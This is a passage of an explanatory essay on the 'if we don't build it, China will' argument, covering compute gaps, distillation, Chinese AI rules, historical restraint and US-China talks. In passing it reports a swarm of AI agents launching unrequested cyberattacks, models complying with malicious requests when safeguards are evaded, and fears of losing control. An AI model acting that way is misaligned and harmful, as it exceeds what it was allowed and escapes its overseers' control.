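# "If we don't build it, China will": the race argument for joining AI labs and against slowing down

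## The argument, its premises and the people who make it

The race argument is the claim that slowing AI at home, usually the United States, is pointless or harmful because China would build it anyway. Some people use it to justify a career in AI. An engineer who is uneasy about building ever more powerful AI may reason that somebody will build it regardless, and that it had better be somebody in a democracy. Others use the argument in politics to argue that no government should order the industry to stop.

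Most people state the argument in a sentence or two and spell out little of the reasoning. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, an early rebuttal, opens with a Microsoft executive who doubted that Chinese institutions would slow down because American ones had chosen to, and who compared the contest to the Cold War. Nonzero calls this argument "Because China".

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Capabilities work mainly makes models more powerful rather than safer. A pause is a halt to training more capable models, whether by one country or company alone or by agreement. Pacing means slowing the improvement of capabilities without halting training. The lead is how many months or years one country's best models are ahead of the other's. Compute means the chips and data centres that AI runs on. Export controls are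 US limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), the US restricted the equipment first, in 2019, then added AI chips in 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next three years.

### Four premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. China can and will build advanced AI if the West does not.
2. No agreement can make both hold back.
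3. It is therefore better to go fast and be first.
4. So a person should join a frontier lab, and a government should not slow the labs down.

The first premise makes two claims, that China is able to build the technology and that it intends to. A country may want a technology but lack the chips to build it, or have the means but prefer to use them for something else. The argument also depends heavily on its premise about agreements. If Washington and Beijing could strike a deal and check that each kept it, China's ambitions would be a reason to negotiate rather than to race.

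Getting from there to "be first" depends on what a lead is worth. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, endorses President Trump's view that whoever wins AI, wins. That amounts to a belief in decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Anthropic, in its May policy paper *2028* (2026), warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and instead describes an ongoing contest for advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot stop while China carries on, but asks what the lead is supposed to be in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more of its factories, and a drone still needs minerals, energy and an assembly line however good its software is. Nonzero argues that a country that hurries AI into a divided society and falls into disorder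 has also lost to its rival.

The last premise contains two conclusions, one about what a state should do and one about what an individual engineer should do. A person could accept either without the other.

### The defenders' case

Anthropic's paper gives the fullest statement of why it matters who builds powerful AI first, starting with repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, which has limited their reach. Powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications, and to China's export of such tools to other autocrats. The evidence about present practice is solid, but it supports being first less directly, since a Chinese government running a few months behind would have the same tools a few months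 later. Anthropic answers that whoever leads will shape the rules and norms for everyone else, which is harder to show.

Who builds a capability first matters more plainly for military power. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces are already buying commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. It expects that a government could field a new capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Its best example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to attack American infrastructure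 before anyone had patched the vulnerabilities.

Another danger is that a careless developer builds powerful AI first. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, against 8% for American reference models. Chinese labs also often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. The gap is real, though the percentages come from one model and one technique. Anthropic also says that when the two countries' labs are close, American firms too feel pressure to release models without prudent checks, which complicates the case for speed.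 It wants a larger American lead and would get much of it by holding China back, through tighter export controls and action against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combines the military worry and the worry about carelessness in a dilemma that Bauschard quotes. Amodei argues that either projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will risk the loss of control over AI that American companies are trying to prevent, or they will avoid that risk and be able to dominate democracies by force, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard objects that Amodei fears AI may escape human control and yet imagines it obeying Beijing. This doesn't refute the dilemma, which covers both outcomes, but the dilemma does assume that American companies will succeed in preventing a loss of control.

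Defenders outside Anthropic tend to be blunter. Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence contractor Palantir, addresses the engineers in an essay that Pirate Wires republished. He thinks they believe their technical brilliance gives them special political wisdom, and that by restricting AI in America they hand an advantage to actual tyrants. He compares this to the early debate over nuclear weapons, when, he says, clever people argued for policies that weakened America and doomed millions behind the Iron Curtain. His immediate objection is to builders who try to control how the government and the military use what they have built, which is narrower than an objection to a pause.

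Politicians apply the argument to regulation. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The same month, David Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that America must win the race and urged export controls as the way to do it. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). He also said that companies that want to slow down should do so, and that AI needs independent auditors and more transparency. If slowing down would lose America's edge, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or companies chose it. Johnson's remarks therefore make better sense as an objection to government compulsion, with China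 as the reason given.

### Three versions that people run together

"We can't slow down because of China" may mean any of three things.

The race argument may mean that America should never slow down. Leavy argues this and thinks America can win either by building the open-weight models on which the rest of the world relies or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks pacing would endanger both. Tests before release and an owner who can recall a faulty model do not fit open-weight models at all, and he believes China is already ahead in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months.

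"If we don't build it, China will" may mean that America should slow down only if China verifiably does too. People who hold this view share the fear of coming second but do not rule out an agreement, so their position depends almost entirely on verification, the means by which each party can check that the other is keeping its word. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes the science of verification as nascent. It also cites a statement in which nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies ask for the tools to pace automated AI development deliberately, so there is support for slowing down inside the labs as well as among their critics.

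The argument may also mean that America should use part of its lead to work on safety while export controls protect the rest. Amodei told ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead, one might use six months to make sure that one's own models are safe and still be ahead, whereas evenly matched rivals don't have that time to spare. He added that there are two ways to stay ahead, to accelerate or to hold back the adversary, and export controls do the latter. How much time this version allows for safety depends on the size of the lead. Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months" in May 2026 and thought that better enforcement of the controls might lock in 12 to 24 months. Using six months for safety would leave 18 months of a 24-month lead but only two months of an eight-month lead, which explains why people who want to slow down on these terms talk so much about chips.

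All three rule out slowing or stopping far beyond what the lead allows unless China makes a matching commitment. Only "never slow down" is a reason to reject pacing outright. Anyone willing to give up part of the lead already accepts some slowing, so the remaining disagreement is about how much.

### Where Amodei stands

Amodei's position is hard to classify because within three months he argued both for slowing AI and against pausing it. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thought a slowdown would have made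 little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce those dangers.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
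- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to do, so it needs government support.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

By Bauschard's account of the essay, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China. Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Stan (2026) reported these requests and Beijing's angry response in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

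In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He also says that the question of whether to work in the field at all haunted him early on. He answered that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that when many actors can build it, a careful one can improve how the others behave, which he calls the "race to the top".

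On 6 December Amodei wrote on X that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the freeze would have to be verifiable. Amodei rated the chance of China joining as "very low" but added that "we should try". He thought it more realistic that democracies would bring in their own controls, including export measures that constrain China, while the Chinese Communist Party limited AI at home because AI threatens its rule. By then Anthropic had announced its own slowdown steps, including a 14-day wait before using new models to help build their successors.

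The December condition removes one of his November objections to a pause, since China could not build AI first if it had also paused. His other two objections have nothing to do with China, and they were part of why he called a pause undesirable. So his position has moved, at least in emphasis. He would now slow down only as far as the lead allows, join a verified global pause if one were available, and refuse to halt alone.

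### How the race framing took hold in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the race framing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked American intelligence officials for billions in public money, saying that China had already begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company had to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks.) One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal in 2018, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors.

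In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls the following year. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, senior officials came to think that AGI was near and that whoever reached it first would dominate permanently. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many policymakers and think tanks also see the pursuit of AGI as a zero-sum contest.

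The Trump administration kept the race framing but reversed the policy. Trump's advisers cared less about AGI and more about getting the world to run on American technology, and his AI adviser David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. The chipmaker Nvidia called export controls misguided. People have therefore used the same slogan to justify both cutting off China's chip supply and selling it chips, which suggests that the premise of a race does little to determine policy.

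Critics say that people who make the race argument profit from it. Transformer lists Pentagon contracts for Palantir and Scale AI, two companies whose chief executives warned loudly about China. It also describes a website, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to it, including looser copyright rules for training data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay on beating China to AGI and soon afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion. Transformer discloses that its own main funder also paid for work at two of the think tanks that appear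 to have shaped Biden's policy.

People's motives do not settle whether their argument is sound. Transformer grants that some advocates are sincere, and a lobbyist with a contract to win may still be right about what China will do. The advocates' interests also conflict. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while Anthropic competes with Chinese models and wants the sales stopped. They cannot both be right about export controls, and what each stands to earn does not show which one is. But these interests are a good reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, beginning with what China can build and what its government wants to build.

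## Would China build it anyway? Its capacity, aims and rules

The first premise depends on whether China can build superhuman AI, whether it intends to, and whether it would do so about as soon if America slowed down. Chinese labs can clearly build models close to the frontier. It is much less certain that their government wants to race to superhuman AI, or that the labs would move as fast if they were following a slower America.

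### The gap in models

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail the best American ones range from about two months to eight or more. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so the figure depends on when in the release cycle it is measured.

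Other methods give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that K3.1 Pro's predecessor was six months behind and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practice.

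The choice of test explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even without meaning to, so private tests are probably the better guide.

These estimates all cover only publicly available models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and if American labs are holding back more than Chinese ones, the American lead is longer than estimated. Mowshowitz also points out, in discussing K3, that although the gap had shrunk in months, each month now contained more progress.

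### The gap in compute

China is much further behind in compute. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest AI data centres, but has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated this figure for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment, because the heat it can remove shows how much power the servers can draw. They then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out which chips were probably in the buildings.

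They estimated that the chips now running at Horinger match the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison. Their 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's computing power. They think only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Huawei cannot quickly make up the difference. Somala and Bye (2026) find in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each does less. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that an AI chip needs beside it. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but that its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold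 to ninefold.

But Chinese labs also use chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China's remote access to foreign data centres is equivalent to about 1 million H100s this year and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure equals about twelve Horingers, or slightly less than one Colossus 2. American chip sales could add more. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 at the earliest.

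What China can build depends partly on how much computing power the US government lets it buy and rent. A shortage of computing power already affects Chinese companies. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

A complete cutoff would slow Chinese labs but probably wouldn't stop them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but to train on Chinese ones, despite the drawbacks, when they can't get anything better. The delivery company Meituan claims to have already trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.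 Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

### Why a follower can stay close

Distillation helps explain how labs with so little compute stay within months of the frontier. A developer puts difficult questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" model on them. The student's developer then doesn't have to repeat all the trial and error that went into the teacher.

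Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 experiment, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters adds that distillation, as this method is called, cannot copy everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

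People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and neither account includes a measurement.

Events in the autumn of 2026 were a rough test of whether Chinese labs depended on copying American models. American labs strengthened their defences against distillation, and for about two months Chinese labs released nothing that drew much notice. Many people took this as proof that Chinese labs had relied on copying. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, called the plainest counterexample to the idea that Chinese models are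 all distillation. Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own work on architecture and training methods.

The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, and Moonshot could have used material that it or others had gathered before the defences were in place. A better test may be under way. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Washington and the American labs acted in November against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. If the gap widens a good deal during 2027, that would suggest Chinese labs depended heavily on American chips and models, though it wouldn't show which of the three mattered most.

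If Chinese labs learn from American models, every American advance helps them advance too, which weakens the case for racing. But labs only a few months behind already have skilled people and working methods, and would not stop just because American labs did.

How far China would pull ahead during an American pause depends on how fast its labs could advance after catching up. Suppose America leads by six months and its labs halt for a year. Chinese labs that kept up their present pace would catch up after six months. For the other six months, they would have no stronger model to learn from and far fewer chips than American labs had when they led. At half their present speed, they would finish the year three months ahead, and at a tenth, less than three weeks ahead. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

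Even so, the example partly supports the defenders, since a year of unilateral restraint would use up the whole lead in either case. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that China would arrive just as soon whatever America did.

### What Beijing wants

Several China specialists doubt that the Chinese government is racing to superhuman AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says the United States and China are pursuing different goals. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits his view, since it aims for AI devices and agents to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030 but sets no target for building superhuman AI. The documents Reuters reviewed also fit his view, because in them Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough to spread through manufacturing.

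A government might choose this course even if it wanted to be the strongest power in the world. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that spread new technologies widely through their economies gained the most from past industrial revolutions, and that inventing them first mattered less. On this view, a country competes by putting AI into factories.

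In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh finds little evidence that China has been in a winner-takes-all race to AGI. He worries that American talk of such a race could start one, because Chinese leaders will have a reason to race if they hear often enough that the US seeks permanent dominance through AI.

Other evidence suggests greater ambition, and the clearest comes from the companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward superintelligence.

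The government's own statements are harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the standard Chinese term for AGI. But the term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University, take China's interest in AGI seriously and think people who watch only large language models miss much of it. With a colleague, they argued in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that China is also pursuing AGI by building AI into the industry and daily life of a whole city. If they are right, a policy of spreading AI through the economy isn't evidence that China lacks interest in AGI.

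It is also hard to judge Beijing's aims from its actions, because a government short of chips would stress practical uses that need little computing power whether or not it also wanted superintelligence. The sceptics have the stronger case on stated policy, since no one has produced a Chinese plan to reach superhuman AI by some date and dominate the world with it. That is only limited reassurance, because Chinese companies that want to build the technology could do so without the government racing, as long as it let them carry on.

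### What the rules restrain

Whether Beijing would let them carry on depends partly on its rules. China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, and a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to take several steps:

- **Register the algorithm.** Under rules in force since 2022, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They state what kind of algorithm they use and for what, and submit an assessment of their own. This gives the regulator a record of who runs what.
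- **Pass a security assessment.** The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require this of the same kinds of service. A technical document of February 2024 set out how to test a model: the developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025. Most of the risks it lists concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights.
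- **Label the output.** Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and hidden ones in the file's data. This restrains deception and does nothing to limit how capable a model may be.

The national AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, comes closer to addressing the concerns of people who want a pause. It covers the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control. But it is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to support AI research and strengthen monitoring of AI's risks, but it does not set a level of capability at which a developer must stop.

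Defenders of the race argument reply that most of this is censorship. A model that will not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre may still help someone break into a power station. They are right about the content rules. The Interim Measures also do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a lab could train a very dangerous model and use it for its own research without going through the assessment.

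China's existing controls may still matter for safety. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, has argued that officials can reuse tools such as the algorithm registry for other purposes as they gain experience. A regulator that can hold up a chatbot over its political answers could also hold one up over the information it gives about viruses, if the Party decided to. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Sheehan and Scott Singer found that Beijing tightens control when it feels confident about its technology and economy, and loosens it when it feels behind. If that pattern holds, feeling further behind would make China less likely to regulate, which complicates the safety argument for a larger American lead.

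One recent proposal does deal with dangerous capabilities. In October 2026 China published draft export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict the export of tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure and government systems. Because these are export controls, they would not limit what Chinese labs may build at home.

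### A Chinese lab that held something back

About a week after the draft appeared, Moonshot announced that it had deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found that the safeguards on K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. K3 was much less capable at hacking than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

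For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the environments in which the model practises tasks, while trying to keep its general coding skill. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability. Training is a sensible stage at which to intervene, because open weights cannot be recalled after release.

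The cut had a real but limited effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The released version of K3.1 Pro failed twice as many tasks as the version without the cuts. But it was still far better at hacking than K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. They were enough to put K3.1 Pro just below DeepSeek's rival open model on this test instead of above it.

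Moonshot released a somewhat weaker model than it could have, and no Chinese law in force is known to have required this. So the blunt version of the race argument, in which Chinese labs release whatever they can build, is false in at least this case. But Moonshot trained the stronger model to make the comparison, so it limited what it released, not what it built. Its promise not to push the frontier of cyber capability also lets it release more each time somebody else moves that frontier, and by Moonshot's own account the best closed models are still ahead of K3.1 Pro.

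## Could both countries hold back? Past restraint and present talks

The premise that no agreement can make both countries hold back rests in large part on the belief that, historically, somebody always builds a powerful technology in the end. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, questioned that belief in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog.

### Technologies that nobody built

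Maas searched the history of technology for things that people had good reason to want, and often thought inevitable, but delayed for decades, gave up or never started. His research is unfinished, and he presents the cases as candidates. Some of the delays were accidental. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and infighting delayed India's nuclear bomb. In other cases, a government chose to reject a technology because of its cost, a treaty, public pressure, a quarrel between institutions or fear of what it might do.

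Nuclear weapons provide more cases of restraint than any other technology. By Maas's count, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Only ten countries have ever built a bomb. Argentina and Brazil were rivals, but around 1990 they both gave up their military nuclear ambitions and set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear material. The two leaders, the United States and the Soviet Union, built tens of thousands of warheads. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that countries further back can stop, but it offers little evidence that the leaders will do the same.

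The superpowers turned down some weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, had plans for a 10-gigaton weapon, about 200 times as powerful as the largest bomb ever tested, but nobody built it. During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds to wash out enemy supply routes. Maas credits treaties with ending such weather modification programmes, and the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the main treaty, which dates from 1977.

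So rivals can hold back, sometimes without a treaty. How relevant this is to AI depends on what they gave up. A country with hydrogen bombs had little need of radioactive dust, and it is hard to think of a target that would require a 10-gigaton weapon. By contrast, both governments want advanced AI for their armies and economies.

Maas thinks people reason this way too readily. He argues that they remember new weapons and failed treaties but mostly forget technologies that nobody built, so restraint looks rarer than it was. When they find a case of restraint, they tend to assume that the technology could never have worked and that states would have raced for it otherwise. Maas accepts that this is sometimes true, but he finds a few cases in which governments held back because of real concern about risks, treaty commitments or their international standing. He also notes that his list includes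 only cases with a public record.

The point about memory is persuasive, but it doesn't show how often restraint succeeds. Maas collected technologies that people held back from and did not count the ones they wanted and built. His list is enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens, but we can't use it to estimate the odds of restraint on AI.

Some of the cases are also open to dispute. Maas writes that American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine. One reader objected that weak batteries were a much more likely cause, since batteries have improved about fivefold since 1990 alone. Another replied that the causes are hard to separate, because more demand for electric cars would have brought more investment in batteries. The first reader's argument is stronger, but the weapons cases don't depend on this example.

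Maas gives reasons to expect less restraint with AI. Past projects were easier to stop when they needed long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell in the meantime, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and so could end it in the early 1990s. Today several companies in two countries are building AI, and they can sell each model while developing the next. Maas adds that AI lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. In 2022 he did not endorse restraint, but thought it worth studying as a backup in case AI proved too dangerous.

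### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations. Later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026".

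People have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone." But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for a call. In mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Abiri (2026) points out in the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

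Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to want something similar. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the accounts of what they agreed differ:

- **Xi's remarks.** The state news agency Xinhua, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control.
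- **Trump's account.** He told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- **Bessent's account.** He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also has him putting it more narrowly, as a rule that no *major* military operation should begin without a human being involved.

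Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that Xinhua's report includes no military pledge and that neither side has explained how one would work. Xi and President Biden made a similar pledge in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more decisions, but neither pledge restricts how capable a model may be.

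It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of the AI dialogue they had promised for November. Xinhua and Reuters reports on the leaders' meeting don't mention it. On 24 November, Abiri still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The talks have produced a way to exchange warnings and some agreement in principle, which the strongest form of the premise would rule out. But nothing agreed so far would slow any training run. On the day he met Xi, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Three days earlier, his administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

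### How Beijing read the pacing plan

By then, Chinese officials had reacted to Amodei's September essay on pacing AI, an American proposal that went much further and paired a slowdown with tighter export controls. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". An editorial in Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

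Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei is openly trying to widen the American lead even though he accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

The plan's design makes this reading understandable. Democracies would slow down only as far as their lead allows, and export controls would lengthen that lead. China would therefore go without chips now so that American labs could take more time and still be ahead at the end. In return, it would get the prospect of an agreement whose terms nobody has written. A Chinese official could share all of Amodei's fears about AI and still reject that bargain.

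Defenders can answer that the controls give Beijing a reason to negotiate, because Washington could offer to ease them in exchange for limits it can verify. That is a fair point, but it holds only if Washington is willing to ease them. After Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of restricting chips and keeping America's lead, and nothing in his reported remarks suggested such a trade.

The angry response should not count for too much either. Less than two weeks after the editorial, the same government agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The editorial also warned that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so Chinese state media are at least willing to use that danger as an argument.

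### What inspectors would have to check

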